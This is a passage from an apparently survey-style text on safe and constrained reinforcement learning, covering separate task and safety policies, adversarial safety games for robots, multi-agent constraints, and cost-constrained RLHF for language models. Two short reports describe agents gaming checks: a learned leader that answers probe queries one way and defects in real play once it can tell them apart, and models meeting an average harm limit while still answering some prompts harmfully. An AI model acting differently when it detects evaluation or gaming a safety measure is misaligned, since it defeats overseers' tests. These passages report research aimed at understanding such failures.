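| SAC with a multiplier and a double-sized policy network | 0.67 |
| FOCOPS | 0.11 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.04 |
| SAC, unconstrained | 0.03 |

SAC (soft actor-critic) is an algorithm that reuses old data. SEditor can score above 1 because it sometimes does the task better than the unconstrained agent. The control with a double-sized network shows that SEditor's advantage doesn't come just from having more parameters. Some of the advantage depends on how the editing is done. When the editor replaced proposals outright, performance on the Safety Gym tasks fell. When it minimised the size of the change instead of the lost return, the agent learned almost nothing on the racing task with obstacles.

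The table also makes DESTA's results look less impressive. Most of the gap between PPO and SEditor disappears when the single policy uses SAC. DESTA is built on SAC, but the only multiplier methods Mguni and colleagues compared it with were versions of PPO and TRPO, which need much more data. A comparison with SAC plus a multiplier would have been fairer.

SEditor has no prior knowledge of danger, so it violates constraints while it learns. Its violation rate also sometimes oscillated around the target late in training.

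### Copying an unsafe policy and correcting it

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Correction from Baseline*, use a safe policy that learns to do the whole task by imitation. A baseline policy, π_B, maximises reward and ignores safety. The safe policy, π_S, stays as close to it as the constraint allows:

minimise E[ ‖π_S(s) − π_B(s)‖² ] subject to a limit on unsafe steps.

The multiplier on the constraint starts at zero, so the safe policy first copies the baseline and then gradually departs from it where the baseline is dangerous. After training, the safe policy is used on its own.

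They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to run along a path without leaving it or going faster than 1.5 m/s:

| Method | Return / cost after 1 million steps | Return / cost at convergence | Steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and safe policy | 898 / 1.8 | 898 / 1.8 | 0.5 million |
| CPO | 550 / 3.6 | 915 / 2.7 | 10 million |
| PPO with a multiplier | 571 / 3.3 | 944 / 2.7 | 10 million |
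| TRPO with a multiplier | 546 / 3.5 | 918 / 2.2 | 10 million |
| SAC with a multiplier | 330 / 2.9 | 450 / 2.1 | 6 million |

The method needed 12 to 20 times fewer steps, but three of the alternatives eventually earned slightly more reward. In a second task, a robot arm had to push a cube around an obstacle. The safe policy started from a pretrained baseline and succeeded about 80% of the time. A safety layer added to the same baseline reached about 50%, and CPO stayed below 30% even after copying the baseline. Each figure comes from only three training runs.

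The slightly lower final return is expected, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their problem isn't equivalent to the original one. The safe policy closest to an unsafe baseline isn't always the best safe policy. If the baseline drives through a closed tunnel, the nearest safe behaviour may be to stop at the entrance, even if the best is to take another road.

The method also does nothing to make training safe. The baseline policy chose half the actions during training, and on the running task it violated the constraint at almost every step. Zhang and colleagues state that they aim to produce a policy that is safe once trained, not to prevent violations during training. The method also isn't much of a game, because the baseline's objective doesn't depend on what the safe policy does.

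### How separate are the two objectives?

Mguni and colleagues call DESTA's objectives "fully decoupled". The formulas are separate, but the Task Agent's return still depends on what the Safety Agent does when it takes over, and the Safety Agent's cost depends on the situations the Task Agent gets into. Because the Safety Agent's objective leaves out the task, nothing in it favors the more useful of two equally safe actions. SEditor gives up the separation for this reason and penalizes the editor for lost return.

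The agents can reach an equilibrium that is a bad outcome. Suppose DESTA's intervention decision depends only on the state, and the Safety Agent takes over everywhere. Nothing the Task Agent proposes then has any effect, so even a reckless task policy is a best response. If that policy is reckless enough, permanent control is also the Safety Agent's best response. The two policies then form a Nash equilibrium, even though the Task Agent has learned nothing. Training isn't guaranteed to avoid this equilibrium, and no equilibrium limits violations unless the designer has built a limit into the game.

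### Does the task policy depend on the corrector?

DESTA doesn't penalize the Task Agent for interventions, so the Task Agent can keep proposing dangerous actions if takeovers barely reduce its reward. In that case, the Safety Agent has to stay on after training. A good safety record for the pair is weak evidence that the task policy is safe alone, as with the drone that failed in every episode without its filter.

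A frozen task policy avoids some of this because it can't learn to rely on help. But Yu and colleagues argue that SEditor's task policy shouldn't be frozen even if it is pretrained, because the editor changes the results of the task policy's actions. For example, a car that brakes automatically at bends may have a different best route from one that doesn't.

Some methods aim for a policy that can work without a corrector. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) overrides dangerous actions only during training. According to Microsoft Research's *Research talk* (2021), it guarantees safety both during training and afterwards, when the intervention mechanism is removed, and in experiments the final policy was safe to deploy without the mechanism. Dependence on a corrector therefore results from how the agents are trained,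 and designers can avoid it.

### When learning against a best response fails

A leader that learns by trial and error can fail to learn a Stackelberg equilibrium even if the follower always plays a best response. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) prove this in *Oracles & Followers* for both tabular Q-learning and policy-gradient methods.

In the counterexample, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The follower gains 1 by defecting but loses 2 whenever the leader defects. The leader's best policy is to cooperate at first and then copy the follower's last action. The follower then always cooperates, because if it defected it would gain 1 and lose 2 at the next step. The leader therefore gets no data about how to respond to a defection while it follows this policy. It sees defections only when it tries other policies. In those cases, the leader immediately loses 1 if it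 punishes a defection, and the learning updates push it away from punishing.

A safety policy could lose a skill in the same way. If it takes over at every fast approach to a bend, the task policy may stop making fast approaches, and the safety policy then gets no more practice at handling them. *FAITH* (2026), a recent method for robots with many state variables, keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations partly to prevent this kind of forgetting.

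Gerstgrasser and Parkes's remedy is to let the leader experience the follower's adaptation. At the start of each episode, the follower queries the leader's policy to see how it would act in various states, and these queries become part of the leader's training data. In small repeated games, this approach found the equilibrium in about 50,000 steps, while the results reported for an earlier method came after 1.28 billion. However, the leader must not be able to distinguish the queries from real play. When given a signal that distinguished them, it learned to respond to the queries as if it would retaliate and cooperate, then defected throughout the game.

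The players' relative learning speeds also matter. In *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020) studied a game between a policy and a learned model of the environment. Updating both players simultaneously was slow or unstable, so they made the follower learn quickly and the leader slowly.

Even players that know the environment exactly can cycle for ever instead of settling on an equilibrium. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, bound the error in the leader's values after k updates by

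6γ^k/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ).

The first term shrinks to zero, but the second remains. For the leader, ε is the most that the follower's chosen response can improve the leader's value over any other response, and a matching condition applies to the follower. ε is therefore small only when the players hardly affect each other. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no value can exceed 100, yet an ε of 0.1 allows a permanent error of 30. Jeong and Lee prove that an ε of 200 always satisfies the conditions, but the bound then allows an error of 60,000 and so guarantees nothing.

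### Later work mostly avoids the game

DESTA seems to have no published replication, and Yu and colleagues discuss it without testing it. Work on separate policies has continued, but recent methods mostly replace the learned intervention game with a fixed rule. *Guardian* (2025) changes each proposed action to the nearest one in a safe set. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) gives an acrobatic humanoid robot three policies and a rule for switching between them. One policy carries on with a move, one aborts it, and one makes the robot fall with less damage.

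*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) is closest to DESTA because it trains a task policy and a backup policy at the same time. The backup policy minimises the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The agent takes the task policy's action only if the backup policy could take over afterwards with a risk below ε_t, the allowance for that step. The allowances add up to at most ε, the total risk the designer accepts. If ε is 1% and is split equally over 1,000 steps, each step's allowance is 0.001%.

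This removes the two main weaknesses of DESTA. The designer sets a probability instead of a penalty, and the backup policy's objective doesn't depend on the task policy, so the agents don't have to learn best responses to each other. If the agent starts in a state from which the backup meets the limit, and the risk estimates are correct, the combined policy meets the limit too. Goodall and Belardinelli can guarantee this from the beginning of training only when the agent knows the transition probabilities. Otherwise the agent has to learn them or estimate the risk directly, and the proofs cover problems small enough to list every state in a table.

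## Games against a worst-case opponent and among several agents

The two players in DESTA control the same machine, but game theory can also describe what happens outside it. A careful driver can still crash because the brakes are worn, the road is icy or another car pulls out. A designer can treat everything uncertain about the world as an opponent that tries to cause a violation, then look for a policy that stays safe whatever the opponent does. Other drivers need a different treatment because they have their own aims and safety limits and may also be learning.

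### A braking car with an opponent

Suppose the next state depends on the current state s, the controller's action a and the opponent's action b:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, b_t).

The designer sets the opponent's range of actions. A margin function, g(s), is negative when the state s is a failure. For the car and the wall, g is the distance to the wall. The outcome of a game is the smallest margin that ever occurs, which the controller tries to maximise and the opponent tries to minimise. A sum of margins would be a poor measure, because plenty of room early in a journey doesn't make up for a later collision.

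The reachability value, V(s), is the outcome when both sides play as well as possible from s. It obeys a recursion called the Isaacs equation:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max_a min_b V(f(s, a, b)) }.

The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the smallest margin after the next step. The opponent has an advantage because it chooses b after seeing a. The states where V is at least zero form the largest region in which some policy can stay safe against every disturbance in the range.

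At 20 m/s, a car that can slow by 5 m/s every second needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose an opponent can remove up to 1 m/s² of braking, to represent worn pads or a wet road. The car can then rely on only 4 m/s², so its stopping distance rises to 400/8 = 50 metres. While it is moving towards the wall, its value at distance x and speed v is

V = x − v²/8.

At 45 metres and 20 m/s, V is −5. The car can stop if the brakes work perfectly, but in the worst case it hits the wall at about 6 m/s. At 60 metres, V is 10. If the car brakes fully for a tenth of a second, V stays at 10 if the opponent does its worst and rises to about 10.5 if the opponent does nothing. If the car coasts for that time instead, V falls to 8.

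Computers can solve the recursion on a grid, but only for systems with up to five or six state variables. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) notes that an accurate model needs 12 for drone flight and 30 to 50 for a walking robot.

### Training the opponent along with the controller

For larger machines, researchers learn an approximation of the value. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains a controller together with an adversary that tries to destabilise it. In *MAGICS* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues criticise this early method for ignoring how the two players' objectives depend on each other.

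Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, applied adversarial training to the safety game. The training loop is:

1. The controller and the opponent play simulated games, and the algorithm records the states, actions and margins.
2. A critic, Q(s, a, b), learns to predict the target (1 − γ)g(s′) + γ min{ g(s′), Q(s′, a′, b′) }, a discounted version of the recursion in which primes mark the next step.
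3. The controller learns to raise Q and the opponent learns to lower it.
4. The algorithm plays saved versions of the policies against each other and keeps a leaderboard of the strongest.

The ISAACS paper tested its method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the exact worst-case opponent for comparison. Relying directly on the learned model usually worked but led to some violations.

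Training two opposed policies can also oscillate, much as a policy and a Lagrange multiplier do. MAGICS makes two changes to prevent this. The opponent learns faster than the controller, so it stays close to a best response. The critic also becomes a Stackelberg leader, which means that its updates allow for how both players will react to them. If ω, θ and ψ are the parameters of the critic, controller and opponent, and L is the critic's prediction error, the critic follows

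∇_ω L + (∂θ*/∂ω) ∇_θ L + (∂ψ*/∂ω) ∇_ψ L.

Ordinary training uses only the first term. The other two describe how the players' best parameters, θ* and ψ*, shift when the critic changes. Wang and colleagues prove that training converges to a local equilibrium if the networks start close enough to one. Each update takes about 5.5 times as much computation with A2C and 10.5 times as much with SAC, though an approximation reduces the SAC figure to 1.8.

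They tested the A2C version on a pendulum that the controller had to swing up and balance while the opponent pushed against it. The table gives the share of games that each controller won:

| Controller | Against MAGICS opponent | Against opponent from MAGICS without the extra critic terms | Against baseline opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 79% | 67% | 75% |
| MAGICS without the extra critic terms | 36% | 41% | 38% |
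| Baseline with equal learning rates | 60% | 58% | 53% |

The extra critic terms seem to matter most, since a faster opponent without them produced a worse controller than the baseline. MAGICS didn't clearly produce the strongest opponent, though, because its own controller beat that opponent more often than it beat the other two. With SAC, the MAGICS controller's advantage over the baseline was only a few percentage points.

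Wang and colleagues also tested MAGICS on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, while a person tugged it from different angles. In training, the opponent's pulls never exceeded 50 newtons. The MAGICS policy kept the robot safe for the whole 25-second test, even though the pulls peaked above 120 newtons. An ISAACS policy failed under a smaller peak force. A person can't repeat exactly the same pulls, so this comparison is less precise than those in the simulated games.

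### Filters that simulate the rest of the game

Because the learned ISAACS policy is imperfect, Hsu and colleagues use it as the backup policy in a safety filter. For each proposed action, the filter calculates a region containing every state the race car could reach if the backup then took over, under any disturbance in the range. It allows the action only if the whole region is free of collisions. With this filter, the car had no violations even against the exact worst-case opponent.

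The drawback is that the calculated region also includes states the car could never reach. Nguyen and colleagues report that the ISAACS filter intervened about five times as often as a filter that overrides only when necessary.

Their gameplay filter simulates a single match instead. After the proposed action, the learned safety policy plays against the learned opponent for a fixed number of steps. The filter allows the action if the robot reaches a stable stance without failing on the way. The outcome of the match is

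max over τ of min{ ℓ(s_τ), min_{t≤τ} g(s_t) },

where ℓ is zero or more when the robot is in a stable stance. As with Yun and colleagues' drone filter, another controller can then keep the robot safe there. Nguyen and colleagues ran the filter on two kinds of real four-legged robot, using a full model with 36 state variables. It protected them against strong tugs and terrain that the model didn't include.

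The robot must be able to stay safe after it reaches its target. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 robot had to jump a 25 cm gap while a simulated opponent pushed it with up to 30 newtons. A filter that only required the robot to arrive safely often got it across, but left it vulnerable to failing as it landed or steadied itself. A filter that also required the robot to stay safe afterward had a significantly higher success rate.

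Filters that switch to a backup at the last moment are fragile, because even a small error in the estimated value can make the switch too late. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, instead use the learned value as a barrier function. Each action must satisfy

min_b Q(s, a, b) ≥ β(V(s)),

where β sets how much of the current value the machine must keep. With β(V) = 0.9V, the car at 60 metres must keep V at 9 or more after the next tenth of a second. Coasting would lower it to 8, so the car has to start braking gently. A switching filter would let it coast until V was almost zero and then brake as hard as possible.

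With exact values, this filter provably keeps the machine safe throughout the largest region where safety is possible. In a simulated test of a learned version, an opponent pushed a Go2 robot's body with up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the barrier filter, in 38% with a switching filter and in 16% with no filter. The switching filter alternated between policies so rapidly that the robot made little progress.

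This test favoured the barrier filter because the opponent that attacked the robot was the same one the filter used to predict attacks. The test doesn't show how the filter would perform against a different opponent that found better attacks.

### When the learned opponent is too weak

Nguyen and colleagues justify simulating a single match by arguing that a strategy that beats the worst-case opponent also beats every other opponent. This is true, but a learned opponent may not be the worst case. If training produces an opponent that removes only 0.5 m/s² of the car's braking when it could remove 1 m/s², the estimated stopping distance from 20 m/s is about 44 metres. A filter would then treat 45 metres as a safe distance, even though the car would crash in the real worst case.

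An opponent that misses the best attack makes the machine look safer than it is, while a poorly trained controller, like a poor backup policy, only makes the filter too cautious. A designer with limited computing time may therefore do better to spend more of it on the opponent than on the controller.

Training the opponent against more controllers can strengthen it. Oh and colleagues point out that an opponent trained against one controller may respond badly to the different actions that a filter chooses, so they trained theirs against controllers saved from several training runs. Their robustness guarantee still covers only opponents whose parameters are close to those of the learned one, and it assumes that none of these opponents is stronger than the learned one.

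The ISAACS filter avoids this problem by checking every disturbance in the range, though the extra interventions are a serious drawback. For small systems, researchers can compare a learned solution with an exact one. Oh and colleagues did this for a pendulum with two state variables, and the learned safe region nearly matched the exact one. None of the 20 runs that started near the region's edge failed, even against a numerically computed best response. This is good evidence that the method can work, but nobody can make the same comparison for a robot with 36 state variables.

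### The price of preparing for the worst

The safety margin grows quickly as the assumed opponent gets stronger. If the opponent can remove 2 m/s² of braking, a car needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. It needs 100 metres if the opponent can remove 3 m/s² and 200 metres for 4 m/s², and at 5 m/s² it can't stop at all. The car has to keep this distance every day, even if its brakes are weak on only one day in a thousand. The worst case can also be unrealistic, because real gusts of wind aren't timed to hit a robot when it is off balance.

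Designers can partly address this by choosing the range of conditions carefully. Nguyen and colleagues describe the conditions under which a machine must be safe as a "social contract" between its operator and the public. A narrower range allows better performance, but the guarantee doesn't apply outside it. If the designer can estimate how likely each disturbance is, a chance constraint may be more suitable than a worst-case one.

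A machine can also reduce its uncertainty as it operates. *Deception Game*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, includes the robot's learning process in the safety game, so the robot's policy accounts for what it can learn later. For example, a car could test its brakes gently while still 100 metres from the wall. If they work fully, it can approach faster. This test can detect worn pads, which won't change before the car reaches the wall, but on dry road it can't detect ice further ahead.

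### Learning from an adversary that tries to fail

The opponent in these games acts alongside the controller, whereas in AdvEx-RL the adversary controls the agent itself. In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani first train a policy to cause as many safety violations as possible. They then train a safety policy to behave as differently from it as possible, measured by KL divergence. A separate policy performs the task.

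The training objective also favours actions for which the adversary's critic predicts a low cost, because a policy can differ from the adversary's and still be dangerous. For example, if the adversary always steers left into a barrier, a policy that steers right into a ditch is different but also unsafe.

During operation, this critic estimates the cost that would follow if the adversary took control after the proposed action, and the safety policy takes over when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The estimate is very pessimistic, since a driver who wants to crash can do so from almost anywhere. It is still useful because it discounts later costs, so it is highest when a violation could happen soon.

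Rahman and colleagues tested AdvEx-RL against seven other methods on simulated navigation tasks, replacing some of the agent's actions with random or deliberately harmful ones. Most of the methods were safe without interference but became much less safe as it increased. AdvEx-RL kept a safety score above 75%, and Recovery RL was generally second. The score is the average share of an episode's maximum length that passes before a violation, so an agent that crashed three-quarters of the way through every episode would score 75%.

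The safety argument assumes that the adversary is optimal and that every state has a safe action, which excludes cases such as a car already too close to a wall to avoid hitting it. Training the adversary also requires many deliberate violations, so it is practical only in simulation or where failure does little harm.

Separate task and safety policies could also trap the agent in a loop, with the task policy repeatedly moving it towards danger and the safety policy moving it back. Rahman and colleagues looked for such loops in 100,000 test episodes and found none.

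### Can a safe robot also be competitive?

A cautious policy can be easy for an opponent to exploit. If a robot always backs away from a possible collision, its opponent can win by driving straight at it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied this problem with a touchdown game between two Go2 robots. The robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot approaching the other faster is at fault.

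They measure a policy's weakness by its exploitability:

exploitability(π) = V* − min over opponents π′ of J(π, π′),

where V* is the payoff when both sides play perfectly and J(π, π′) is the policy's payoff against π′. A policy with zero exploitability does at least as well as V* against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is highly exploitable, but choosing evenly at random has zero exploitability.

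Wu and colleagues used MAGICS to train a safety filter against a worst-case opponent. They then trained the robots to play with the filter on, and kept it on afterwards. They prove that if the filters are perfect, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game with both players restricted to safe policies. This extends the earlier result that a perfect filter doesn't lower a single agent's best return. Their proof doesn't cover a reckless opponent, who might accept a 10% chance of falling in order to run much faster.

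They compared their method, S2C, with four others in a simulated tournament, both with and without the same filter added after training. They also ran a version with one attacker and one defender. Each arrow shows the effect of adding the filter after training:

| Method | Touchdown game: wins | Touchdown game: safe | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 77% | 90% | 78% | 88% |
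| Ending training episodes at a violation | 56% → 51% | 84% → 88% | 68% → 46% | 70% → 69% |
| Fixed penalty | 53% → 54% | 76% → 89% | 51% → 42% | 69% → 77% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 37% → 45% | 69% → 92% | 63% → 50% | 68% → 76% |
| CPO | 38% → 41% | 65% → 84% | 22% → 31% | 47% → 71% |

Filtering helped competitive play when the robots trained with it. Adding the filter after training usually made them safer, but it barely changed how often they won the touchdown game, and three of the four methods won less often in attack and defence. Wu and colleagues found that policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupted them often. Robots trained with S2C also discovered feints and sudden turns earlier in training, probably because they spent less time learning how not to fall.

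In the touchdown game, the strongest opponent's win rate against S2C was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. For the other methods, the gap was 54 to 75 points. But Wu and colleagues chose these opponents from the policies already in the tournament rather than training new ones to beat S2C, so its true exploitability could be higher. Even with the filter, S2C violated a safety rule in about one game in ten.

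The robots also faced a person, with ten trials in each role. As an attacker, S2C scored in seven trials and stayed safe in eight. The next best method, which ended training episodes at a violation, scored in five and stayed safe in six. As a defender, S2C held out in seven trials and that method in six, but the difference is too small to mean much. CPO stayed safe in all ten defending trials but stopped none of the attacks, because it avoided challenging the person.

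### Several agents with limits of their own

Most encounters between machines aren't zero-sum. Two cars that meet at a junction both want to get through quickly, and neither wants a crash. A constrained Markov game, as Kushwaha and colleagues define it, gives every agent its own reward and its own costs. Agent i tries to

maximise J_i(π_1, …, π_N) subject to J_{c,i}(π_1, …, π_N) ≤ d_i.

Every agent's policy appears in every constraint, so whether a policy is feasible for one agent depends on what the others do. Suppose two cars are merging, and each can go fast for a return of 10 or slow for a return of 6. The chance of a collision is:

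| | Car 2 fast | Car 2 slow |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 fast | 30% | 2% |
| Car 1 slow | 2% | 1% |

If each car must keep this chance below 5%, it may go fast only when the other goes slow. With a limit of 1.5%, a slow car beside a fast one would break its constraint and could do nothing about it.

Agents that learn separately can fail even if each one checks its own constraint. Suppose two cars both start slow. Each calculates that going fast while the other stays slow would raise its collision risk only to 2%, so both speed up, and the risk becomes 30%. Each then calculates that it has to slow down, and the cycle repeats.

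The game also has more than one equilibrium. If the cars can't randomise, either car can go fast while the other goes slow. If they can, there are infinitely many equilibria, because when a pair of probabilities puts the collision risk exactly at the limit, neither car can gain by changing its own. With a limit of 5%, both cars could go fast about 35% of the time, for an average return of 7.4 each. Or one could always go fast and the other about 11% of the time, for average returns of 10 and 6.4. The second arrangement has a higher total but is less fair, and the constraints don't determine which the cars should choose.

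### Taking turns and following a leader

MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation) extends CPO to teams whose agents share a reward but have separate costs. The agents update their policies one at a time. Each update accounts for the changes that other agents have just made, and a trust region keeps it small. If the merging cars took turns like this, the first could switch to fast, and the second would then stay slow because going fast would no longer be feasible. In theory, MACPO guarantees that reward rises and the agents stay safe, but in practice it has to approximate the updates, as CPO does.

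In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng and Gu (2024) criticise such methods because an agent often lacks a good model of the others. They treat two cars as the leader and follower in a Stackelberg game and give each its own cost limit. The problem is bilevel because the follower's optimisation is nested inside the leader's.

In the merging example, the leader can work out that if it goes fast, the follower will have to go slow. This selects one equilibrium immediately. Zheng and Gu argue that having a leader generally reduces the number of equilibria and makes them more stable, which should help learning converge.

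Constrained Stackelberg Q-learning (CSQ) handles a few discrete actions, such as changing lane or slowing down, by checking every pair of actions. For continuous steering and throttle, CS-MADDPG trains a policy network for each car and uses Lagrange multipliers to handle the cost limits. The leader's update includes a term for how the follower's action changes with the leader's.

Both algorithms, CSQ and CS-MADDPG, were tested in simulations with two learning cars. In the merging task, CSQ had no collisions once training had converged, while Bi-AC, an earlier leader–follower method without safety constraints, crashed about 10% of the time. Results at a roundabout were similar. At a junction without traffic lights, CS-MADDPG earned about the same reward as MACPO and was slightly safer. On a racetrack, CS-MADDPG earned several times as much reward as the other methods.

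Both methods in the merging comparison had a leader, so the result shows the value of adding constraints rather than of having a leader. The racetrack comparison is more relevant to the value of a leader, but CS-MADDPG had extra information there. Zheng and Gu attribute its success partly to the follower seeing the leader's action before choosing its own. Real cars would need to communicate to do this and agree on who leads. The leader usually received more reward than the follower, so agreement might be difficult.

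A leader also relies on the follower to respond as expected. If the follower is a human driver who goes fast anyway, the chance of a collision is 30%. A car that can't rely on cooperation can treat the other driver as a worst-case opponent and go slow. If both cars do this, they need no agreement and the chance of a collision is 1%, but their combined return is 12 instead of 16.

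## Safety constraints in training language models

A language model does harm through what it writes, such as instructions for laundering money or false claims about a medicine. The constrained problem applies to language models with few changes. The model is the policy, the user's prompt x is the state, and the whole response y is the action. A learned reward model R(x, y) scores how helpful the response is, and a learned cost model C(x, y) scores how harmful it is. An episode is usually one prompt and one response, so expected cost is an average over prompts and the model's possible responses to them.

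These methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a model on people's preferences. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good responses, which gives a reference model, π_ref. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model is trained to predict their choices. Developers usually assume that people prefer response y to y′ for prompt x with probability σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where R is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO trains the model to maximize its reward minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from π_ref. The penalty keeps the text fluent and makes it harder for the model to exploit errors in the reward model.

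### Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, people have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgement. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separated the two. Crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or harmful, checking 14 categories such as violence and privacy violation. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

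The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. For the cost model, let y_w be the more harmful response in a pair and y_l the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. Training minimises the average of

−ln σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − ln σ(s_w C(y_w)) − ln σ(s_l C(y_l)).

The first term teaches the model which response is worse. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it.

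Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead, and updated the Lagrange multiplier by

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(E[C] − d).

The logarithm keeps λ positive. If λ is 1, the step size α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to about 1.08. The limit d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. Before each later round, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training data.

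Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of its responses harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. In direct comparisons, human ratings put the final model 364 Elo points ahead for helpfulness and 238 ahead for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of the time. They also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well on both measures. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the same searches that supplied the training prompts, so the results are probably weaker evidence of how the model would handle new kinds of attack.

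### How an average limit hides harmful responses

Suppose a model's responses have a cost of −1 on 90% of prompts and +5 on the other 10%. The average is

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4,

so the model meets a limit of zero even though it responds harmfully to one prompt in ten. Because the average is below the limit, the multiplier falls and training puts more weight on helpfulness. If the safe responses became even more cautious and their cost fell to −2, the average would fall to −1.3 without preventing any harm.

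A car's cost function is normally zero or more, so harmless journeys can lower the average cost but can't cancel out a crash. A learned cost for text can be negative, which makes the averaging problem worse because safe responses can cancel out harmful ones. The model in the example would exceed a limit of −3. But if safe responses had a cost of −10, a model could meet that limit with 40% of its responses at +5.

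Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and show that it happens in practice. In their tests, the model Dai and colleagues released had an average cost of −12.5, but about 9% of its responses still had a cost above zero. They also took a model that met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe, and found that further training under that limit didn't make it safer.

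### Penalising each harmful response

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging:

E[ max(0, C(x, y)) ] ≤ 0.

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the model breaks the constraint. The left side can't be negative, so a model meets the constraint only if it has zero probability of producing a response with a positive cost.

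In each batch, RePO trains on the safe responses for helpfulness alone. For the unsafe ones, it uses the same combination of reward and cost as PPO-Lagrangian. The weight on cost then changes by

λ ← min(λ_max, λ + α × the batch average of max(0, C)).

This weight never falls, so it isn't a true Lagrange multiplier. The usual duality theory doesn't apply either, because it needs a policy strictly below the limit, and max(0, C) can't go below zero.

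Peng and colleagues tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Dai and colleagues had released. They compared it with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a method that trains for safety and helpfulness in turn, directly from preference pairs:

| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
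|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained for safety | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained for safety | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
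| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

RePO had the highest safety rates for both models. But RePO trained against the cost model used in the fourth column, so those figures are probably too favourable. Although RePO penalises every unsafe response, GPT-4 still rated 28% of the RePO-trained Alpaca model's responses unsafe. GPT-4 and the cost model rated responses to mostly different prompts, so the gap between the last two columns doesn't measure the cost model's error directly.

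### Testing the average with high confidence

Developers estimate average cost from a sample, and the estimate can be too low. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in a method called HC-RLHF. They set aside some prompts for a final test and train on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

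m + Ks ≤ d,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled costs. K increases with the confidence required and decreases with the sample size. The trained model then responds to the n held-out prompts and passes if

m + ts/√n ≤ d,

where t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample. If the model fails, the algorithm returns no model. Provided that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

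The model that responds harmfully to 10% of prompts passes this test easily. Its costs have a standard deviation of 1.8, so with 1,000 held-out prompts the upper bound on its average cost is −0.4 + 0.07 = −0.33. The test gives more confidence that the average cost is within the limit, but it doesn't directly limit how often the model responds harmfully.

In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B, every returned model met the limit, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama-3.2-3B more harmless than the Safe RLHF version on 46 of 100 prompts, and less harmless on 29.

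A more basic problem is that Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons and dropped the terms that use safe and harmful labels. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so the data don't determine which cost marks the boundary between safe and harmful. A limit of zero is therefore hard to interpret, even when the test shows with high confidence that the model meets it.

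### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

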